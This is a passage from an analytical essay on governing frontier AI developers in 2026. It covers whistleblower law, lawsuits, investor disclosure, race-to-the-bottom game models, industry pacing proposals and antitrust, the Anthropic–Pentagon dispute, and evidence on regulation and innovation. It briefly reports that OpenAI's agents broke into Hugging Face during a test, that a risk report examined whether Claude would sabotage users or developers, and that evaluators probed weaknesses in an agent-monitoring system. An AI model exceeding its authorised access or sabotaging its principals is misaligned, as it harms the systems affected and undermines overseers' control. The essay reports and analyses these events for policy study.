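SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously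 inside the company, give them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or, on the face of the law, one who goes to METR.

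In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not identify the information or the policies.

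Korbak gave a different account, saying OpenAI had told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

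Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reason to control information about its models and security, and safety researchers handle some of its most sensitive material. But a rule about sensitive information also gives managers a lawful reason to dismiss someone whose candour they dislike, and outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the messages. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking. He said he had given outside researchers a safety document after removing the sensitive parts.

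SB 53 may offer the three researchers little help. Safety researchers are probably covered employees, but the law doesn't list METR or people at other companies among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected. If OpenAI dismissed the researchers for what they told those recipients, they would have to show that the company was really punishing them for something they had reported internally or to the government. California's legislators could close this gap by adding evaluators invited in by the developer to the list. Employees would still need a clear rule on which secrets they could share, and that rule would also protect the company.

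The dismissals also affect the quality of outside evaluation. METR relied on about fifteen interviews in which Anthropic staff explained what the numbers meant. If employees elsewhere conclude that they could be fired for speaking frankly to an evaluator, evaluators will get the documents without the explanations. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

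### Consumer law

A court or regulator can compel answers, which neither an evaluator nor an index can do. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), their attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people contemplating suicide or violence. OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

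On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as part of an inquiry into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek heavy penalties if the company later violates it.

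These tests work well on a claim such as "our parental controls alert you if your child is in danger". Investigators can try the controls, read the company's internal test results and find parents who relied on the promise. A claim that a company's AI will benefit humanity is hard to test this way. No customer can show that it was false when they subscribed, and a court would probably treat it as a general boast that nobody should rely on.

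Consumer law also requires a consumer who has been harmed or is likely to be. A family whose child died after talking to a chatbot has a claim a judge can recognise. A developer that cuts its safety research in half to release a model sooner may have harmed nobody yet, even if it has made a catastrophe more likely. A company could therefore settle all of these lawsuits, make its chatbot much safer for teenagers, and continue to drift from its stated purpose.

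California's suit over the Hugging Face incident relates more closely to OpenAI's stated purpose, because it concerns how the company develops models and not just what it sells. But the state must still prove deception or a danger to the public, and does not have to prove that OpenAI neglected its mission.

Lawsuits can reveal how a company treats its purpose, whoever wins. Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late, but at the trial the chair of the company's Safety and Security Committee testified under oath about delayed releases. Documents from the case showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, to examine his dealings before OpenAI sells shares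 to the public.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic has had to give investors much more information since its shares began trading in November. A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and report certain events within days. A company that decides a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, generally has four business days to disclose it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which SB 53's reporting rules did not cover, might have been material at a listed company.

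The penalties are also of a different order. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Their damages are broadly the difference between the offering price and the price when they sue. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, so it sold about 980 million shares. Suppose that investors discovered a misleading statement about safety and the price fell to $73:

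980 million × ($83 − $73) = $9.8 billion

Anthropic could reduce this amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes, but even a tenth of it would be about a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

Once a company is listed, federal law also protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a superior, a federal agency or Congress. Anyone whose original information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money, whereas SB 53 offers no such reward.

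Investor law, however, protects people who buy shares, and they care about the share price. A company that told them it intended to put growth ahead of safety would be complying with the law. Investors would have reason to complain if a safety failure threatened profits, but much less if the company neglected a danger that mostly threatened other people.

### When exposure changed what companies did

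Outside reviews have changed documents and perhaps some practices. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers, Anthropic gave METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the company to update the public report to match. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

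Publicity after the Hugging Face incident seems to have had a wider effect. OpenAI went on to disclose several other safety incidents it had kept quiet about, and set up a process for reporting them. It was also facing investigations in several states, so embarrassment was only one of the pressures on it.

Rankings have had much less visible effect. The *AI Safety Index* panel wants companies to promise to pause whatever their competitors do. Anthropic moved away from such a promise between the first and last of the three editions in the table, and xAI fell from a D to an F over the same period with no obvious consequences. The transparency index recorded an improvement in 2024 that did not last.

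Two stories about OpenAI from May 2024 show that what publicity can achieve depends on how much the company must give up. Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within about a week, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. Some of those employees soon signed a public letter demanding a right to warn about the dangers of AI.

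In the same week, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and in 2023 OpenAI had pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune's sources said managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for much less. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by releasing former employees from their agreements, whereas keeping the pledge would have taken scarce chips away from its products. OpenAI had already disbanded the team and did not bring it back after the publicity. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts three more safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved since then, the latest shortly before the Hugging Face incident.

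## When rivals and governments push against a stated purpose

Directors and regulators can restrain careless or greedy managers. This is harder when keeping a promise, such as OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team, would put the company behind competitors that made no such promise, or when a government wants the company to break it.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to launch a model and must decide whether to finish their safety tests or skip them. Customers will spend $20 billion on the two models. If both developers make the same choice, they launch together and split this equally, but if only one skips its tests, it launches first and takes $18 billion. Skipping the tests also leads to accidents that cost the developer $5 billion on average. The table shows expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

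| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| A skips | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B tests, A earns $13 billion by skipping its test and $10 billion by testing. If B skips, A earns $5 billion by skipping and $2 billion by testing. Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by skipping, and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip their tests and earn $5 billion each, although both would rather have tested and earned $10 billion each.

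A board that cares about its company's purpose can accept a $3 billion loss. But if B skips its tests anyway, A's restraint prevents only A's accidents and leaves A with a tenth of the market and less money for its next model. Directors who believe the company must stay at the cutting edge to do any good may then conclude that its purpose requires skipping the tests. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

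A penalty changes the outcome if developers expect it to cost them more than $3 billion. If they expect it to cost $4 billion, a developer that skips testing earns $9 billion if the other developer tests and $1 billion if it doesn't. Testing still earns $10 billion and $2 billion in those cases, so both developers test. If regulators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

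A and B could also promise each other to finish their tests. If neither can check on the other, the promise changes nothing, because each still gains $3 billion by breaking it. If they can check, each can promise to test for as long as the other does. Let q be the chance that A discovers in time that B is skipping its tests, and responds by skipping its own. By cheating, B can then expect to earn:

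5q + 13(1 − q) = 13 − 8q

This is less than the 10 that B earns by testing if q is more than 37.5%. The checks can therefore miss a lot of cheating and still work, but they have to happen before the launch. Checking that early is difficult with AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that developers can train models in secret and copy the weights, and that nobody may know which capabilities are dangerous until a model has them.

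The example also assumes that customers and staff don't reward a developer for being careful. Amodei disputes this with his idea of a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If a reputation for safety were worth more than $3 billion to A, it would finish its tests without any penalty or agreement. Amodei's evidence is anecdotal, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Recruits and customers can also reward only the practices they can see, which excludes much of what happens during training.

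### More competitors, more enmity, more information

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

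A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

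se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
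| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These figures are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. In every column, disaster is more likely with more teams or more enmity. However, adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If they all know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is dangerous.

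The model deals with what teams know about each other's capabilities, not their safety, so it may not count against the disclosure that most AI governance depends on. Its teams cannot see how careful the others are and respond, as A and B can when they check each other's tests. A sensible reading is that a developer should tell outsiders a great deal about its precautions, but tell competitors less about how far ahead it is. This view makes Anthropic's redactions from METR's report easier to defend, although progress and risk are hard to separate when the risk comes from the speed of progress.

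The model's results depend on the drastic assumptions that there is one race, one winner and no regulator, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release models every few months and share the market. They can also cause harm before anyone has won, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### When regulation helps and when it hinders

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. Developers in the model can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the other developer's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, so they reach the final prize first, but they risk, with probability p, a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

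In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the profits along the way. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. They are therefore better off being safe together if:

1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s

But a developer can also take the whole prize by ignoring safety while the other is safe. Because of this temptation, safe behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). For developers who work 1.5 times as fast when they ignore safety, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

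| Risk of a setback | What developers do | What is best for them as a group | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignoring safety | Harmful, because it slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore safety | Being safe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Act safely | Being safe | None |

Regulation helps in the middle range, where developers would otherwise harm themselves as a group. As more developers join the race, that range grows, and the range in which they act safely without regulation disappears.

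In a long race, everyday profits matter more than a distant prize, so safe behaviour is common, and sometimes too common. Han and colleagues found that where the risk was low or moderate, closer monitoring could make the group worse off by discouraging useful risk-taking.

This result is a poor argument against laws on catastrophic risk. In the model, social welfare is the average payoff of the developers in the race, and setbacks fall on the developers who cause them. Han and colleagues also tested a version with shared setbacks, but only among the participants. If an accident could also kill people outside the race, safety would be worth requiring at risks much lower than 33%. The model is more convincing for ordinary products, where a failure mainly harms the company that sold them.

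Regulators also need to know which range they are in, and Han and colleagues built the model partly because data on the race were hard to get. Their later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), offers a way around this by letting developers choose whether to enter binding agreements, with sanctions for those who break them. This produced good outcomes for the group in every short-race scenario the researchers considered. Such agreements resemble the promise between A and B, and depend just as much on someone detecting and punishing violations.

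People playing such a race respond to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and earned more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had expected more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

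In one analysis of an experiment, players' odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after their opponent had made one. Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, though the evidence for that was weaker. The researchers had planned neither analysis in advance, and chief executives with boards and lawyers may behave differently from players in an experiment. Still, the results suggest that evidence of a competitor's caution might slow a developer more than another warning about the danger.

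### Proposals to slow down together

AI developers began asking for such an arrangement in 2026. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. It expected to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

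The Hugging Face incident in July brought the companies closer together. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, some of them senior executives, published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Altman also said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

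On 12 September Dario Amodei published a three-step plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

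Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step that does not depend on competitors. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Altman promised to do the same and that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". President Trump rejected the idea, saying that slowing down would help China. He called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

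Six weeks later, Anthropic explained its position to investors in its listing documents. Mowshowitz concludes from them that Anthropic will accept evaluators even if other developers do not, but thinks any further pacing must cover the whole industry. He also finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if it fails at this. Anthropic therefore wants to slow the process its business depends on but says it cannot safely do so alone, which is A's position in the two-developer race. The training delay and other steps it took alone in November are small compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks would help.

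In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the race, and he doubts that the industry can police itself. A slowdown could preserve a leader's advantage. Karpf also noted in his newsletter (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay Anthropic's share sale. But a self-interested motive does not make the proposal wrong. If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement that works must benefit all of them, including the leader.

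### Is a joint slowdown an illegal agreement?

Antitrust lawyers are suspicious of agreements that benefit every competitor, because the two-developer table could also describe a cartel. Two sellers who restrict their output both earn more, but each is tempted to cheat, so they need to monitor each other. Unlike a cartel, which harms its customers, a safety agreement may protect the public, though the same agreement can also harm customers.

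Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. As Lawfare explains, they treat a narrow group of agreements as illegal per se, whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output can fall into that group. A credible pause in AI development has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but these details also make it look more like an agreement about when competitors will bring products to market.

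On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay. They also argue that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less, and they cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination.

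*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers oppose replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. But slowing down alone is the choice that a developer in a race has least reason to make.

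The subscribers' case looks weak on the facts so far. They have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising an essay on the same day is not obviously one. The clearest matching promise, to admit outside evaluators, doesn't limit anyone's output. A timetable for slowing down would give the subscribers much better evidence. No court appears to have ruled by early December, but even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about the next meeting.

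Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least allow them through a "narrow waiver". Altman answered that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new law before starting. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) takes the companies' difficulty more seriously, arguing that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when these clearly help.

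Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they seem to have different kinds of talks in mind. Companies that share methods for testing models have a good defence under the rule of reason, but those that agree on how fast their models may improve have a much weaker one and would probably need a waiver. Critics have reason to insist that any waiver be narrow, since companies that meet to discuss the pace of development could also discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers.

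A law limiting every developer's speed would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It could also impose the penalty that a voluntary pact lacks. Unlike the voluntary White House Accord, Amodei's November proposal for legislation would include speed limits in law.

### Google's weapons pledge

Government contracts can also push a developer away from its stated purpose. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract under which Google's software helped the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

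On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without that list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

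This is the reasoning of the two-developer race applied to countries. The argument is that authoritarian states will build the weapons even if democracies hold back. It may be correct, but it could have been made just as easily in 2018, and it can justify dropping almost any limit that a rival state does not observe. Google faced no penalty for dropping its pledge.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

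Anthropic kept its limits on military use and suffered for it. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

These limits were narrow, since the military could still use Claude to help choose targets if a human made the final decision.

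In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department's contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for it.

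The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the department had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the department continue removing Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review, and no later ruling appears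 to have changed the position by early December. Anthropic has won against one designation, but the other still keeps Claude out of the department's systems.

The majority's reasoning is a problem for any developer with a firm purpose. A company that would rather lose a contract than abandon its principles might also change its model to protect them, so the more believable its commitment is, the more easily a government that wants no restrictions can treat it as an unreliable supplier.

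Anthropic could afford this loss. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the whole $200 million contract was worth about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue. In February, however, nobody knew how many contractors and other customers would leave. Anthropic's legal form allowed the refusal but did not require it. Another chief executive could have accepted Hegseth's terms and described military strength as a benefit to humanity.

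### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that a supplier should not have a veto over national defence. As Eastman (2026) summarises the case in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the Pentagon need not depend on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut the military's budget, but nobody elected Amodei or Anthropic's trustees. Commanders also need to know before an operation starts that their equipment will work, even if the manufacturer objects to the mission.

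This argument is persuasive about who should decide how a country fights, but less so as a reason to make a particular company take part. A business can usually decline work, and the department was free to buy from a competitor that accepted its terms. The department's sanctions went further by restricting what other companies could use in their work for it. The California and Washington rulings fit this distinction fairly well, since a government may avoid a supplier it distrusts but may not punish one for its opinions.

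"Any lawful use" also sets a limit only where a law already exists. If Congress has not decided how far the military may automate killing, or how far AI may be used to analyse data about Americans, the phrase leaves those decisions to the officials who want to use the technology. Anthropic's two prohibitions filled part of that gap. If elected officials think a company should not fill it, they can pass laws, which would bind every supplier and give Anthropic less reason to write limits into its contracts.

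The government's position is harder to defend in light of the dispute over pacing, in which Amodei and Altman asked elected officials to set common rules and Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was the president. A developer that accepts the government's position in both disputes would leave military limits to the government and have no common rules on pace. Its own promises would then be the main restraint on how fast it builds, and its competitors would still be pressing it to break them.

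## What regulation did to innovation in other industries

Politicians who oppose common rules for AI often argue that regulation holds back innovation. In early 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit that the EU was "late to the race" because its digital rules had stifled progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* Economists have tested this claim in industries with a longer history of regulation, mostly by comparing companies subject to a rule with similar companies that were not.

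Their results make more sense if we separate the amount of innovation from its direction, meaning what companies invent. Economists usually measure the amount by counting patents, new products or investments in start-ups. If an AI developer moves 50 of its 500 researchers from making models more capable to making them harder to steal, it may do as much research as before, but a study that counted only work on capabilities would record a 10% drop. A law that caused such a move would slow capability progress but might serve the developer's stated purpose.

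### The fiftieth employee

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and take on other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to measure how these duties affect invention. They matched tax records to patents for 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with size, dropped just below 50 employees, and rose more slowly after that.

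Firms with 49 employees might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law, so the researchers also looked at exporters after sudden rises in foreign demand. A French company that already sold cars to China, for example, gained from the Chinese boom without causing it. Exporters generally filed more patents about two years after demand rose, but those with 45 to 49 employees did not. A successful invention would have made them grow past 50 employees, and they apparently preferred to stay small.

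To estimate the cost to the whole economy, the researchers treated the duties as a tax, τ, on the profits of every firm above the line. They found that patenting rose with size 0.949 times as steeply above the line as below it. In their model that ratio equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where η describes how quickly research costs rise when a firm tries to invent faster. They took η = 1.5 from earlier research, which gives:

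(1 − τ)² = 0.949, so τ = 2.6%

A tax of this size reduces innovation by 5.7% in the model, enough to lower France's yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The estimate is rough. The loss is 2.9% if η is 2 and 9.2% if η is 1.3. The estimate also applies a pattern among firms with fewer than 100 employees to the whole economy, although the pattern held when the researchers included firms with up to 1,000.

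Nearly all the missing patents were for small improvements. Among the tenth of patents that later inventors cited most, there was no significant drop below the 50-employee threshold, probably because an invention that will take a firm well past 50 employees is worth the extra duties. Other labour laws may affect innovation differently. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of multinational companies in which strict employment protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones, and a study of US states in which it increased innovation. One explanation for the increase is that people put more effort into an invention if their employer can't easily dismiss them once it works.

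### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of yearly revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and new app launches fell by 47.2%.

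Most of the apps that disappeared were hardly used, and together they made up about 3% of all use. The apps that were never launched may have been a greater loss, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. If developers had dropped only their worst ideas, the remaining new apps would have attracted nearly as many users as before. Instead, each new generation of apps had a 45.3% smaller share of use, a drop almost as large as the fall in launches. In the study's model, users eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

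These figures have no proper comparison group, because GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else was removing apps. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google was responsible for much of the drop. In December 2017 Google had announced stricter technical requirements, and it then removed outdated apps on a larger scale than ever before. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost far fewer in the same months.

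Janßen and colleagues considered whether changes in Google's policies explained the drop, but thought they came too early or too late. They also note that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as other apps. This is weaker support than it seems, because Google was also acting against apps that broke its own privacy rules.

The evidence on new apps is better. Launches fell by about half in Apple's store too, which Google's clean-up can't explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. GDPR probably reduced the number of apps, but I would not rely on the one-third figure.

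Investors also became more cautious. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that after GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals closed by EU technology ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. The drop was largest in the first six months, though some of it lasted into 2019. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%.

A comparison with America can overstate the loss if investors moved their money there. Suppose that Europe and America each have 100 deals a month and investors move ten of them from Europe to America:

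Europe relative to America: 90 ÷ 110 = 0.82, a fall of 18%

Europe has really lost 10% of its deals, but Europe and the US together have lost none. Comparing the EU with countries other than the US showed a similarly large drop. This makes it less likely that a shift to America explains the result, but investors could have moved money to those other countries too.

A newer study by the same team and a fourth economist, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that investors' distance from the EU mattered a great deal. It found that deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. Local investors were presumably better placed to predict how courts would interpret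 GDPR, which nobody yet knew.

The earlier study adds that governments may face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between AI developers. Each country can attract investment by keeping its rules loose, even if all of them would be better off with strict rules everywhere.

### Does regulation explain Europe's technology gap?

Europe has no technology companies to rival the largest American ones. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) attributes this to Europe's lack of deeper advantages that helped American companies grow, and rejects the common view that its laws are to blame. Europe's digital market is split between many countries, its capital markets are thin, its bankruptcy laws punish failure, and it attracts fewer talented immigrants. The timing supports this argument, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were all dominant well before the EU's General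 Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018.

The venture capital figures support her too. Over the past decade, yearly venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the US, according to Jia and colleagues. Assume, generously to her opponents, that GDPR alone had cut the European figure by the full 26.1% that the 2021 study found for deals. Without GDPR, it would have been:

0.2% ÷ (1 − 0.261) = 0.27%

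That is still well under half the American level. The larger part of the gap must come from something else.

Bradford's opponents reasonably reply that they blame the accumulation of rules rather than one privacy law. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft as well as national regulators, describes their complaint as directed at the EU's regulatory framework as a whole. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, listed both regulatory burdens on young companies and weak venture investment as causes of the gap. A study that compares outcomes before and after one law cannot measure the combined effect of dozens of laws.

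These positions conflict less than they seem to. GDPR could have discouraged some European start-ups without being the reason Europe has no Google. For someone deciding whether to pass a new law, it is more useful to know how much that law would reduce innovation, and Bradford's argument doesn't show that the reduction would be zero.

### Approval before sale

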